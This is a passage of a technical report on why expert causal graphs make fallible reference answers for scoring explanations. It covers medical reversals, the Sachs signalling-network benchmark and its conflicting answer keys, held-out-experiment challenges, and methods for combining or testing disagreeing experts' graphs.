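Clinical trials test medical beliefs about causes most directly, because assigning a treatment at random is an intervention. One belief that failed such a test was that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent deaths. Patients who had many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

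The doctors' belief, as a causal graph, was drug → extra heartbeats → death. The first arrow was right, because the drugs did suppress the extra beats. But the drugs' total effect was to raise the risk of death, the opposite of what the doctors expected. An evaluator using their graph in 1985 would have given full marks to an explanation that said the drug lowered a patient's risk, and marked down one that correctly said the drug raised it.

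Such reversals aren't rare among the practices that researchers test. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of *The New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

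The 40% figure is better evidence about contested beliefs in medicine than about basic physiology, and it doesn't mean that 40% of doctors' causal beliefs are wrong. Researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts, not settled facts such as that severe bleeding lowers blood pressure, and editors at a leading journal have reason to prefer surprising results. Many reversals also concern whether a treatment helps enough to be worth using, which depends on the size of its effect and its side effects as well as on whether it works at all.

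Forecasts avoid some of these problems, because experts make them before the result is known. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin and colleagues (2021) asked 137 cancer specialists for the probability that trials in their own speciality would meet their main goal. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The specialists averaged 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

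Again, the questions were hard, since a large trial is ethical only if the answer is in doubt. Experts can do better elsewhere. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts to forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a simple typing task. As a group, the experts came closer to the results than non-experts did, but the non-experts were just as good at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Expertise helped in this case with predicting the sizes of the effects, though all the forecasters knew the results of some comparable treatments beforehand, which gave them a scale to work from.

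### How many errors a graph is likely to contain

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole graph. A graph with 10 variables has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and for each pair the expert has to decide between an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no arrow. If each decision has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole graph is right is:

0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.009

If an expert has a 90% chance of being right about each pair of variables, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 45 pairs among 10 variables right is less than 1%. On average, the expert would get 4.5 pairs wrong. With 12 variables, the median in Tennant and colleagues' review, there are 66 pairs, and the chance of getting them all right falls to about 0.1%. To have an even chance of getting all 45 pairs right, the expert would need to be right about 98.5% of the time on each.

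Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. An expert who misunderstands what a variable means may get all of its arrows wrong and the rest of the graph right. For the same average accuracy, clustered mistakes make a perfect graph more likely, but graphs that do contain mistakes tend to contain more of them.

An evaluator may not need the whole graph. A score based only on direct causes of the outcome uses nine of the 45 pairs, and the chance that all nine are right is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. But experts find direct causes the hardest to identify. A score based on total effects depends on arrows throughout the graph, and in the migraine example, one false arrow between two symptoms reversed the ranking.

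### What the errors do to a comparison of methods

A reference answer with some mistakes can still rank explanation methods correctly, but it may not if the methods make the same mistakes as the experts.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no items, such as "does lactate influence the outcome?", and the experts are wrong about 10 of them. To keep the model's own quirks out of the example, assume that it has learned the true causes, so that a correct claim about the disease is also correct about the model. Method A gets 80 items right, and its errors have nothing to do with the experts'. It agrees with the experts when both are right and when both are wrong:

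100 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 74

Method B gets only 75 items right, but its 25 errors include all 10 of the experts' errors. It agrees with the experts on those 75 items and on the 10 that both get wrong, so it scores 85, which is 11 points higher than the more accurate method.

The general rule is:

score = 100 − experts' errors − method's errors + 2 × shared errors

| Method | Items right | Errors shared with the experts | Score |
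|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 74 |
| B | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Always right | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Copies the experts | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If method B's errors had also been independent, it would have shared an average of 2.5 errors with the experts and scored 70, below A. Independent errors in the reference therefore narrow the gap between the methods but keep them in the right order. Method B scores higher than A if it shares at least five of the experts' ten errors.

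Adding more items of the same kind doesn't solve this. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, the scores would still be 74 and 85, and the evaluator would only be more certain of the wrong ranking. The risk is greatest for explanations from language models that have learned from the same textbooks as the experts. A method that calculates feature attributions from a model's outputs has no such direct way to pick up the experts' mistakes, so a comparison of the two kinds of method would favour the language model.

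Deleting the doubtful items wouldn't restore the right ranking either. On the 90 items that the experts get right, A is correct on 72 and B on 75, so B would still rank higher. A is the better method overall only because it is correct on eight of the ten items that the experts get wrong, while B is correct on none. To give A credit for those eight, the evaluator would need evidence from outside the experts' beliefs, such as a trial that showed those beliefs to be wrong.

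## What happened in a field that already scores against expert graphs?

Causal discovery uses algorithms to infer causal graphs from data. Researchers need correct graphs to test these algorithms against. For two decades, their favourite real-world example has been a graph of how molecules pass signals inside a cell, which biologists pieced together from many separate experiments. Its history shows what can happen when a field scores its methods against expert knowledge.

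### The Sachs network

In 2005 Karen Sachs and four colleagues published measurements of 11 signalling molecules, most of them proteins, in 7,466 individual human immune cells. The cells came from nine experimental conditions, and in seven the team had added a chemical meant to activate or block a particular molecule. The team used an algorithm to learn a causal graph from the measurements, then compared the graph with a "consensus network" from the literature. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (Mooij and Heskes, 2013) describes that network as the product of about two decades of work.

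The consensus network had 18 arrows, and the algorithm found 15 of them, though it drew one of those the wrong way round. It also drew two arrows that some studies had reported but biologists did not generally expect. The team tested one of these, from the protein Erk to the protein Akt, by disturbing Erk in a new experiment. Akt changed and a third protein, PKA, did not, as the learned graph predicted.

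Triantafillou, Lagani and colleagues (2017) point out in *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data* that conditions were favourable. The 11 molecules had no known hidden common causes, the interventions helped determine the direction of the arrows, and the system had few feedback loops. The algorithm could not draw loops, which Sachs and colleagues suspected was why it had missed the other three arrows.

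### One network, several answer keys

Later researchers tested new algorithms against the consensus network, but they used different versions of it. *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* uses the 18 well-established arrows. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* uses 20, the number you get by adding the two unexpected arrows. *Reproducing the causal signalling network in Sachs et al., Science (2005)*, a tutorial for the popular software package bnlearn, uses 17 because it leaves out the three arrows that the original algorithm missed.

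The choice changes the score. The table gives the structural Hamming distance (missing, added and reversed arrows) of the graph that Sachs and colleagues' algorithm learned, and of a graph with no arrows at all:

| Answer key | Distance of the 2005 graph | Distance of an empty graph |
|---|---|---|
| 18 well-established arrows | 3 missing + 1 reversed + 2 added = 6 | 18 |
| 20 arrows | 3 missing + 1 reversed = 4 | 20 |
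| 17 arrows (bnlearn) | 0 | 17 |

The 2005 graph gets a perfect score against the last key because the two are identical. That key suits a tutorial on reproducing the 2005 analysis, but it is a poor test of new methods. A method would be marked wrong for finding one of the three missing arrows, which biologists accept, or for giving the reversed arrow its accepted direction. Researchers can also treat the reversed arrow differently. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* counts no false arrows in the 2005 graph, which leaves only the three missing ones as errors.

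Ramsey and Andrews (2018), in *FASK with Interventional Knowledge Recovers Edges from the Sachs Model*, show that the choice of answer key can reverse a comparison. Against a key with 20 connections, the 2005 graph recovered 85% of them and their own method, FASK, recovered 80%. They then added eight connections that Sachs and colleagues had reported with low confidence. Against this longer key, FASK recovered 64% and the 2005 graph 61%. The extra connections came from the original algorithm's analysis of the same cells, so a new method's score against the longer key partly measures its agreement with that algorithm.

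All three keys in the table also leave out loops. The biologists' own diagram has arrows in both directions between the molecules PIP2 and PIP3. Ramsey and Andrews found that the literature supports both directions, but kept only one in their key. Brouillard and colleagues, including Karen Sachs, say in their review that researchers often drop the loops, that the network differs between studies, and that it is not a definitive account of the biology.

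Even the measurements are in some doubt, because Mooij and Heskes found that 848 values for two of the proteins were identical in two conditions that were supposed to be different experiments.

### Two disputed arrows

Textbooks describe a chain in which the protein Raf activates Mek and Mek activates Erk. If these were the only causal links, a drug that stops Mek from acting on Erk could change only Erk. In Sachs and colleagues' data, such a drug also sharply raised the levels of active Raf and Mek.

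Mooij and Heskes took this as a sign of feedback, although they noted that the drug might also act directly on other molecules. When they ruled out loops, their method drew the arrow from Mek to Raf, opposite to the consensus direction. Their graph resembled the consensus network less than the 2005 graph did, but it fitted the measurements considerably better than either. Some advantage was guaranteed because they had searched for the graph with the best fit, and a good fit does not prove that the arrows are causal. Still, the reversed arrow matches the drug's effect, and it is counted as a mistake when scored against a graph that contains Raf → Mek.

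Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, showed how an algorithm could arrive at this reversal without malfunctioning. They simulated the chain with one addition, in which active Erk dampens the signal at the start:

1. The drug weakens Mek's effect on Erk.
2. With less push from Mek, Erk dampens the start of the chain less.
3. Raf and Mek become more active, until the system settles at a new balance.

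A standard causal discovery algorithm, given only the settled levels, concludes that Mek causes Raf. In the simulation's equations Raf activates Mek, so the textbook arrow describes the mechanism correctly. But the algorithm's arrow is also correct in the sense that a lasting change to Mek's activity changes Raf. Biologists now think feedback from Erk to Raf is very likely, though they do not know its route.

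Blom and Mooij do not claim that their simulation is realistic, and it does not explain why the same drug left Raf unchanged when the cells had also received another activating molecule, ICAM-2. They conclude that the causal structure of this chain "seems far from understood".

Few biologists doubt the second arrow, Mek → Erk. Yet in the conditions that Blom and Mooij examined, cells with more active Mek had neither more nor less active Erk, so FASK left the arrow out and lost a point. Perhaps the team measured the cells too long after stimulating them, since other experiments have found strong correlations between the two proteins. In that case the consensus network is right about cells in general, but algorithms lose points for missing a relationship that barely appears in these measurements.

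So much is unsettled that the benchmark is hard to use for comparing algorithms. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) ran several algorithms on the data and found that their results differed considerably. It could not determine which algorithm was best, because the truth is only partly known.

Checking against a larger collection of expert knowledge was also inconclusive. Triantafillou and colleagues applied two methods to newer measurements of immune cells and compared the results with KEGG, a database of pathways compiled from the literature. One method made 38 distinct predictions. Nine matched KEGG, and 17 appeared there in reverse. Random guessing would have matched about 12, or 31%. But the predictions recurred in independent datasets far more often than expected by chance, so they were not just noise.

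Feedback or a consistent error in the method could explain the reversals. KEGG also pools pathways from many kinds of cell, and some of those pathways may not operate in the cells studied here. Triantafillou and colleagues looked in the data for an experiment that could settle the question. The drug rapamycin should have suppressed the protein S6, which would have let them check whether the proteins supposedly downstream of S6 changed too. S6 did not fall, so the check could not settle the question.

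### How much the field relies on it

Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. About 62% of them used some real data, and 35% of those used no real data other than the Sachs dataset. The best reported distances on Sachs have levelled off at around 12, so the dataset often fails to distinguish between methods.

For comparison, an empty graph has a distance of 17 to 20, depending on the key. Scores might have stalled because the algorithms have extracted all they can from the measurements, or because a method loses points when it avoids the key's errors. The two disputed arrows suggest that both reasons apply, but nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributes.

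The review's most worrying finding is that researchers rarely used a better test that was available to them. An interventional metric measures how well the learned graph predicts the results of an experiment that was held back. The Sachs dataset contains several suitable interventions, but fewer than 5% of the studies using it applied such a metric. Across all datasets, the figures were 9.1% for simulated data and 7.5% for real data. Even when the real data included interventions, 89% of studies did not use them for scoring. Brouillard and colleagues attribute the pattern in the Sachs studies to the consensus network itself, because having a graph to compare with encouraged researchers to rely on that comparison alone.

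### A challenge scored by experiment

The HPN-DREAM challenge, reported in 2016, used a held-out experiment. Teams received measurements of about 45 proteins over time in four lines of breast cancer cells, each exposed to eight stimuli. They had to submit a causal graph for each of the 32 combinations of cell line and stimulus. The data included cells treated with drugs that block certain proteins, but the organisers withheld the results for a drug that blocks mTOR, a protein involved in cell growth.

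The organisers scored each graph by comparing the proteins it placed downstream of mTOR with the proteins whose levels changed when the drug blocked mTOR. Teams attached a confidence to every arrow, so the organisers could measure how well each graph ranked the proteins that changed above those that did not. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random graphs would average 0.5.

The best of the 74 teams averaged 0.78. In a typical setting only about 12 teams did significantly better than chance, and in two settings none did, so the organisers dropped those two from the ranking. Combining all the submissions gave 0.80.

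Existing biological knowledge did very well. The team in second place ignored the measurements and submitted a graph based entirely on prior knowledge. When the organisers combined the prior graphs that teams had used, the result scored 0.79, higher than any individual team. This is some of the most direct evidence that accepted causal knowledge can predict the results of a new experiment. However, it comes from cancer signalling, which biologists have studied intensively, and even there the combined graph did noticeably worse for one cell line than for another.

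The test used only one drug, and it cannot distinguish direct from indirect effects. A graph in which mTOR affects protein A and A affects protein B scores the same as one in which mTOR affects both directly. The test also needs experts, though for a narrower job than drawing the whole graph. They must know which protein the drug blocks and whether it blocks others, choose which proteins to measure, and decide how large a change counts as an effect.

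### A larger test on genes

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to many more interventions. It uses two existing datasets in which biologists turned down the activity of individual genes, 622 in one type of cell and 383 in another, and measured how active the other genes became. An algorithm receives part of the data and returns a list of arrows between genes. The benchmark then computes two scores from the held-back cells.

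The first score tests the arrows the algorithm drew. For an arrow from gene A to gene B, it compares B's activity in cells where A was turned down with its activity in untouched cells. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the values in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other. A larger average distance over all the arrows is better.

An algorithm could do well on this score by drawing only a few arrows with strong effects. The second score therefore tests pairs of genes that the graph leaves unconnected, even indirectly:

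false omission rate = unconnected pairs that show an effect / all unconnected pairs tested

The benchmark counts an effect when a statistical test is significant at the usual 5% level, so even a graph that omitted nothing would have a rate of about 5% from false alarms.

Algorithms that learned from interventions did no better than those that used only data from untouched cells, unlike in tests on artificial data. One of the simplest methods, which orders genes by how much their activity varies, came first on one dataset. Many of the more sophisticated algorithms could not handle so many genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on small groups of genes and joined the results, which may explain part of the disappointing performance. The scores count indirect effects as support for an arrow, so they cannot show that a method has found the right direct causes.

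CausalBench uses expert knowledge as a second check, comparing the graphs with databases of known interactions as well as scoring them on experimental data. Chevalley and colleagues do not assume that an arrow missing from a database is false, and they warn that the databases favour well-studied pathways. They had so little information on one of the two cell types that they substituted interactions from a better-studied cell line. The experimental scores do not need these databases, but they depend on biological judgement about which interventions worked. The benchmark discards interventions that failed to reduce their target gene's activity or changed too few other genes.

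### Lessons for scoring explanations

An evaluator who scores explanations against an expert graph could avoid some of this trouble. The simplest precaution is to publish a fixed, numbered version of the graph and cite that version with every score, because the same result can score a distance of 4 against one version and 6 against another. The evaluator should also keep the output of the methods under test out of the graph. T-FIX has a similar weakness, because a language model drafted its criteria.

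The experts also need to know what an arrow means. In systems with feedback, which are common in medicine, one of the statements "Raf activates Mek" and "a lasting change in Raf would change Mek" can be true and the other false. If the experts believe there is a loop, the graph should record it, even if the scoring formula then has to skip the variables in the loop.

HPN-DREAM also suggests testing the expert graph before using it to test explanations. Clinicians could draw their graph without seeing the results of a recent trial, and the evaluator could check how well the graph predicts those results. A graph that failed this check would be a poor basis for marking explanations wrong.

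The comparison between the two fields fails because causal discovery tries to describe the structure of the world, while an explanation describes a model. For causal discovery, a consensus network is at least an attempt at the right answer, and further experiments can improve it. But suppose someone trains a model on Sachs and colleagues' cells to predict Erk from the other ten molecules. Mek is little or no help in predicting Erk in these data, so the model may well not use it. A faithful explanation would then lose points against the experts' graph, as with the model that relied on dry mouth, and more biological research would not fix that.

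Causal discovery researchers also had a better reason to rely on a consensus network, because experiments on cells are slow and expensive. People who evaluate explanations can usually rerun the model instead.

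## How are disagreements between experts resolved?

Specialists often disagree about what causes an outcome, as the vets did about swine fever. An evaluator can have them discuss the question until they agree, or combine their answers with a fixed rule. Data can rule out some of the answers. If disagreement remains, the evaluator must score explanations against either a single compromise graph or several graphs.

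### Discussion

In the Delphi method, a structured form of discussion, each expert first answers privately. A facilitator then circulates everyone's answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing or time runs out. Anonymity makes it harder for one senior or talkative person to sway the rest, which is a risk at open meetings like those on swine fever.

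Many teams hold a less formal workshop instead. *Reflection on modern methods* (Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues, 2022) describes one about England's online consultations, in which patients and health professionals exchange written messages. The 20 participants included patients, doctors, researchers, health-service officials and people from industry. They met online for two and a half hours in three groups, and a facilitator in each group drew the graph as the others talked.

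The organisers had planned to start with every possible arrow and ask which ones could be removed, so that each missing arrow would be a deliberate choice. But the groups spent most of their time listing common causes of online consultation and its outcomes, and the researchers filled in the missing arrows afterwards.

The researchers had also drawn their own graphs from published studies. For the effect of online consultation on hospital use, they and the workshop participants agreed on seven common causes, including the patient's age and income. The researchers listed six others, such as the patient's gender, and the participants listed two others, the patient's level of English and digital literacy. The final graph kept all 15. The team e-mailed the graphs to participants for approval, but few replied. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that consensus is not always possible and that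 a project may end up with a set of graphs rather than one.

Keeping every suggested cause is reasonable when deciding what to adjust for in a study, but it is lenient as a reference answer for judging explanations. An explanation that named digital literacy would be marked right against the 15 causes but wrong against the seven that both sides listed.

Ramsay, Mascaro and colleagues (2022) got closer to agreement in *Urinary tract infections in children*. A core team drafted a graph, and specialists in emergency medicine, microbiology, kidney disease and other fields corrected it in workshops. The specialists then reviewed a written description of every arrow. The team decided against a full Delphi process because many of the links were uncontroversial and the events followed a clear order in time.

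The team then built a simplified model from the graph, using probabilities from 431 suspected infections and from the experts. The model predicted whether a urine sample would grow the bacterium *E. coli* with an area under the curve of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team didn't compare this with a graph from before the discussion, so the result doesn't show that discussion improved the graph. A model can also predict well when some of the arrows in its graph are wrong.

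Lin and colleagues mention BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi), an online system that makes the Delphi method part of the software. Groups use it to build causal graphs with probabilities. BARD has had funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

Researchers need problems with known answers to measure whether discussion makes experts' graphs more accurate. On an open medical question, experts may agree because they corrected one another's mistakes or because they deferred to one another, and the final graph looks the same either way. The graphs they drew before the discussion are therefore worth keeping.

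### Majority votes can produce a loop

If discussion doesn't produce agreement, the obvious next step is to vote on each arrow. Suppose three experts each draw a chain of three variables:

| Arrow | Expert 1: A → B → C | Expert 2: B → C → A | Expert 3: C → A → B | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Yes | No | Yes | 2 to 1 |
| B → C | Yes | Yes | No | 2 to 1 |
| C → A | No | Yes | Yes | 2 to 1 |

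All three arrows win the vote, but together they form a loop that none of the experts drew. The loop is useless as a reference answer because it makes every variable a cause of every other. Asking about total effects instead of direct ones doesn't help here, since the same three claims still win two to one.

In an example from *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014), one expert thinks that poor crops cause famine and famine causes political conflict. A second thinks that famine causes conflict and conflict ruins crops. A third thinks that conflict ruins crops and poor crops cause famine. Two of the three experts accept each link, so the majority graph runs in a circle from crops to famine to conflict and back to crops.

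They proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more variables, no rule for combining causal graphs can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of loop-free graphs.
- **Acyclicity:** the combined graph never contains a loop.
- **Unbiasedness:** whether an arrow appears depends only on the experts' judgements about that arrow, and the rule treats "yes" and "no" alike.
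- **Non-dictatorship:** no one expert's graph is always the result.

Each condition seems reasonable, so an evaluator has to decide which to give up.

Limiting which graphs the experts may submit restricts them least when they agree on the order of events. If they all accept that age comes before infection, infection comes before organ failure, and causes come before their effects, no vote can produce a loop. Majority voting also avoids loops if the experts can be put in a line so that, for every arrow, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The majority graph is then the middle expert's graph.

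Another option is to require more than a simple majority, which treats "yes" and "no" differently. With n experts and m variables, loops become impossible if an arrow needs more than this many votes:

(m − 1) / m × n

Each winning arrow was then rejected by fewer than n/m experts. A loop has at most m arrows, so fewer than n experts rejected at least one of its arrows. At least one expert must therefore have drawn the whole loop, which the rules forbid.

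This threshold is very high. The causal graphs in Tennant and colleagues' review had a median of 12 variables. At that size, a panel of 12 or fewer experts would have to agree unanimously on each arrow, and a panel of 20 would need 19 votes. The resulting graph may contain few arrows or none, and an explanation would lose points for naming a cause that 18 of the 20 experts accept.

The evaluator can also let the vote on one arrow depend on the votes on others. For example, the experts can vote on the arrows in a fixed order, skipping any that would close a loop. If the three experts vote on A → B and then on B → C, both arrows win and C → A is skipped, which gives expert 1's graph. Starting with B → C and then C → A gives expert 2's graph, so whoever sets the order can decide the outcome.

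Alternatively, the evaluator can choose the loop-free graph with the fewest total disagreements with the experts, counted over every possible arrow. In this example, each expert's graph has 2 disagreements with each of the other two, for a total of 4. Every other loop-free graph has more, so the three experts' graphs tie.

Bradley and colleagues also describe a case where voting on each arrow separately discards a belief that all the experts share. Suppose all the experts think smoking leads to heart disease, but each names a different intermediate step. No arrow gets a majority, so the combined graph has no route from smoking to heart disease. If an evaluator only needs to know which variables affect the outcome, it is better to ask the experts this directly and vote on their answers.

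The remaining options are to accept loops or to appoint a trusted expert. Loops make sense if the biology involves feedback, but the vote created the loop in the table. Bradley and colleagues think it is sometimes acceptable to let one trusted expert decide the arrows and the group decide the probabilities.

One recommendation is to settle the causal arrows before the probabilities, because averaging probabilities can erase a point on which the experts agree. Suppose two experts consider drought and political instability independent. One gives each a probability of 0.8, and the other gives each 0.2. The probability of both together is then 0.64 for the first expert and 0.04 for the second, which averages 0.34. But if the two were independent, their average probabilities of 0.5 would give 0.25. The averaged numbers therefore imply that drought and instability tend to occur together, which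 both experts deny.

### Merging models that fit together

Some apparent disagreements arise because experts have described different parts of the same system. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, in *Combining Experts Causal Judgments*, propose a rule for combining such models, which include equations as well as arrows. For each variable that both models explain, the rule checks whether one of them is a more detailed version of the other. This requires two things:

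1. The variable's parents in the simpler model are its nearest ancestors in the detailed model, ignoring any variables that the simpler model lacks.
2. When the other shared variables have the same values, both models give the variable the same value. Outside influences that appear in only one model stay at a default setting.

The models are compatible if, for every such variable, at least one model passes this test, and if the shared variables have the same possible values in both. The merged model takes each variable's equation from whichever model describes that variable in more detail.

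For example, one doctor might say that each point of dehydration adds 3.5 points of risk. Another might say that it adds 0.5 points directly and 3 through kidney damage. The models are compatible because both give a total of 3.5, and the merged model includes kidney damage. If the first doctor had put the effect at 1 point, the models would conflict and the rule would not merge them.

Alrajeh and colleagues apply the rule to two published models of domestic violence. One covers how arrest policy affects violence and how violence leads to arrest, and the other how an arrest affects later violence. Under some assumptions about the equations, the merged graph matches one that criminologists had already built without a formal rule.

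Merged models never contain loops. According to Alrajeh and colleagues, the rule meets all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except treating "yes" and "no" alike, a condition they consider unreasonable. But it avoids the impossibility result partly by leaving incompatible models unmerged. If two experts use the same list of variables, a variable's nearest ancestors are its parents, so the rule merges their graphs only if the arrows are identical. The rule is therefore useful for joining a kidney specialist's knowledge to a lung specialist's, but it can't resolve a disagreement about arrows between two kidney specialists who use the same variables.

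For incompatible models, Alrajeh and colleagues use probabilities. In their version of the famine example, expert 1 thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, while expert 2 thinks it causes famine directly. Expert 3 agrees with expert 2 and adds that government corruption causes conflict. A policymaker gives the three experts probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 of being right. The rule considers every group of experts who could all be right, and multiplies the probability that those experts are right by the probability that the rest are wrong:

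| Experts who are right | Product | Probability after dividing by the total, 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 2 only | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 only | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The direct arrow from conflict to famine is in every model except expert 1's, so its probability is 0.86. An evaluator could use a probability like this to give partial credit to an explanation that includes the arrow.

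The calculation assumes that at least one expert's whole model is right and that the experts are right or wrong independently. Both assumptions are hard to believe, because even a good expert is unlikely to get every arrow right, and specialists trained on the same textbooks tend to share mistakes. The probabilities are better read as the policymaker's relative trust in each model.

### Weighting experts by reliability

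The policymaker in that example simply chose how much to trust each expert. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate reliability from the experts' answers, even if nobody knows the correct ones. Applied to causal arrows, the method works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer for each arrow as a first guess.
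2. Estimate how often each expert errs, as if that guess were correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the experts with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, that each expert is equally accurate whichever answer is true, and that the experts' errors are independent. An expert who is right with probability p then multiplies the odds of the answer they give by p/(1 − p). This factor is 9 for an expert who is right 90% of the time, but only 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. If one 90% expert says yes to an arrow and two 60% experts say no, the odds are 9 to 2.25 in favour of the arrow, so its probability is 80% even though most of the experts voted against it.

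The method's weakness is step 2, which judges experts by how well they agree with one another. If most of them have learned the same false belief, the method treats it as correct and rates an expert who knows better as less reliable. Before the trial of heart-rhythm drugs, a cardiologist who suspected the drugs were dangerous would have seemed unreliable. It is safer to test experts on questions with known answers, such as the results of trials they haven't seen, though an expert who does well on one disease may do badly on another.

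Lin and colleagues compared weighting experts by accuracy with simple averaging on a network of 37 variables. They used five simulated experts (one good, three moderate and one poor) and tried to recover the causal order from 20, 50 or 100 comparisons between pairs of variables. Weighting recovered the order more clearly for each number of comparisons. But a simulation can't show how well an evaluator would identify the accurate experts in a real panel.

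### Choosing what to ask

Experts' time is limited, and a graph with 20 variables has 190 pairs. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, describe a method for choosing the most useful questions. It starts with many candidate graphs, usually ones that an algorithm considers plausible given some data. The expert sees one pair of variables at a time and says whether there is an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no direct arrow. After each answer, every candidate graph gets a new weight:

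new weight ∝ old weight × probability of that answer if the graph were true

For example, three candidate graphs might start with equal weights. The first has an arrow from X to Y, the second has an arrow from Y to X, and the third has no arrow. The expert gives the right answer 80% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. If the expert says X → Y, the weights become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Bonilla and colleagues leave disagreement between experts to future work, but the same formula can be applied to it. If a second, equally reliable expert said Y → X, the weights would become 0.47 for each direction and 0.06 for no arrow. This is a sensible summary of the two answers, since the experts agree that there is an arrow but disagree about its direction.

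The next question is the one with the largest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the graph were known

The gain is zero if all the candidates assign the same probabilities to the answers, or if the expert would only guess. It is large when the candidates confidently predict different answers.

The researchers tested this on artificial graphs, on Sachs and colleagues' measurements of signalling molecules, and on 50 genes from CausalBench. For the signalling molecules, asking 40 questions reduced the structural Hamming distance by about 14. On the genes, performance fell at first, but from 100 questions onwards the method clearly outperformed the alternatives, including choosing questions at random.

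In all of these tests, a program played the expert. For the signalling molecules, it took its answers from a 17-arrow version of the consensus network, and the researchers measured success by distance to that same network. Getting closer to it shows that the method chooses questions well, but doesn't show that the network is right or that a biologist would have given those answers. Forty questions is also a lot for 11 molecules, which have only 55 pairs.

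The method still did at least as well as the alternatives when the simulated expert was much noisier or biased towards one direction. Bonilla and colleagues also proved that the method eventually finds the true graph, as far as the data and the answers allow, if it keeps asking about every doubtful pair and the right answer is always the most likely one. The second condition fails for any pair about which a real expert firmly believes something false. Repeating the question wouldn't help, because the expert would keep giving the same wrong answer and the method would count each repetition as new evidence.

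### Checking the graphs against data

A causal graph implies that some variables are independent, so data can contradict it. In the sepsis graph from the first section, age affects lactate only through organ dysfunction. Among patients with the same degree of organ dysfunction, older ones should therefore have no more lactate than younger ones. Suppose one expert draws an arrow from age to lactate and another leaves it out. If hospital records show a clear association between age and lactate among patients with the same degree of organ dysfunction, the second expert's graph is missing something, although it may be an unmeasured common cause rather than the arrow.

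A large graph implies many independences, and some will fail even if the graph is right, because statistical tests make errors and hidden causes are common. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, ask whether an expert's graph fails less often than a random one:

1. List the independences that the graph implies, and count how many the data violate.
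2. Keep the pattern of arrows but shuffle the variable names, and count again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times.
4. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs with no more violations than the expert's graph.

That share is a p-value. If it is above 0.05, the expert's graph is not significantly better than random, and Eulig and colleagues call it falsified. They first check that few of the shuffled graphs imply the same independences as the original, because the test cannot distinguish between graphs that do.

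They applied the permutation test to accepted graphs for three real datasets: the Sachs measurements, the fuel consumption of cars, and delays in a cloud computing system. The data violated 8%, 50% and 22% of the independences implied by the respective graphs. All three graphs passed the test, the Sachs network with a p-value of 0.031, but someone who expected only the usual 5% of false alarms would have rejected them all.

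Eulig and colleagues also imitated experts with partial knowledge by creating graphs with errors. One kind of imitation expert knew every arrow among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On the real datasets, this expert's graphs failed on average when it knew 80% of the variables or fewer. In another version, the researchers removed, reversed and added arrows, and the graphs failed once there were half as many errors as true arrows. These imitation experts guess at random where they lack knowledge, whereas real experts make plausible mistakes, which may be harder to detect.

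Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a graph, and a graph that passes may still have several wrong arrows. The test is more useful when one of two competing graphs fails, because the evaluator then has a reason besides seniority to prefer the other.

Ankan and Textor (2025), in *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, use independence tests to correct a graph instead of judging it as a whole. The tests look for pairs of variables that still seem related after accounting for what the graph already explains, and for arrows that seem unnecessary. Someone with knowledge of the field then decides which way each new arrow should point. In a simulation, this method outperformed algorithms that use only data once the person chose the right direction at least two times out of three. Many experts should be that accurate, since the order of events often reveals the direction. But outperforming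 an algorithm doesn't make the finished graph accurate enough to judge explanations wrong.

*From Guess2Graph* by Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2026) gives experts a smaller role. The experts' guesses guide the order in which an algorithm runs its statistical tests, but do not replace the tests.

### Why data cannot settle every dispute

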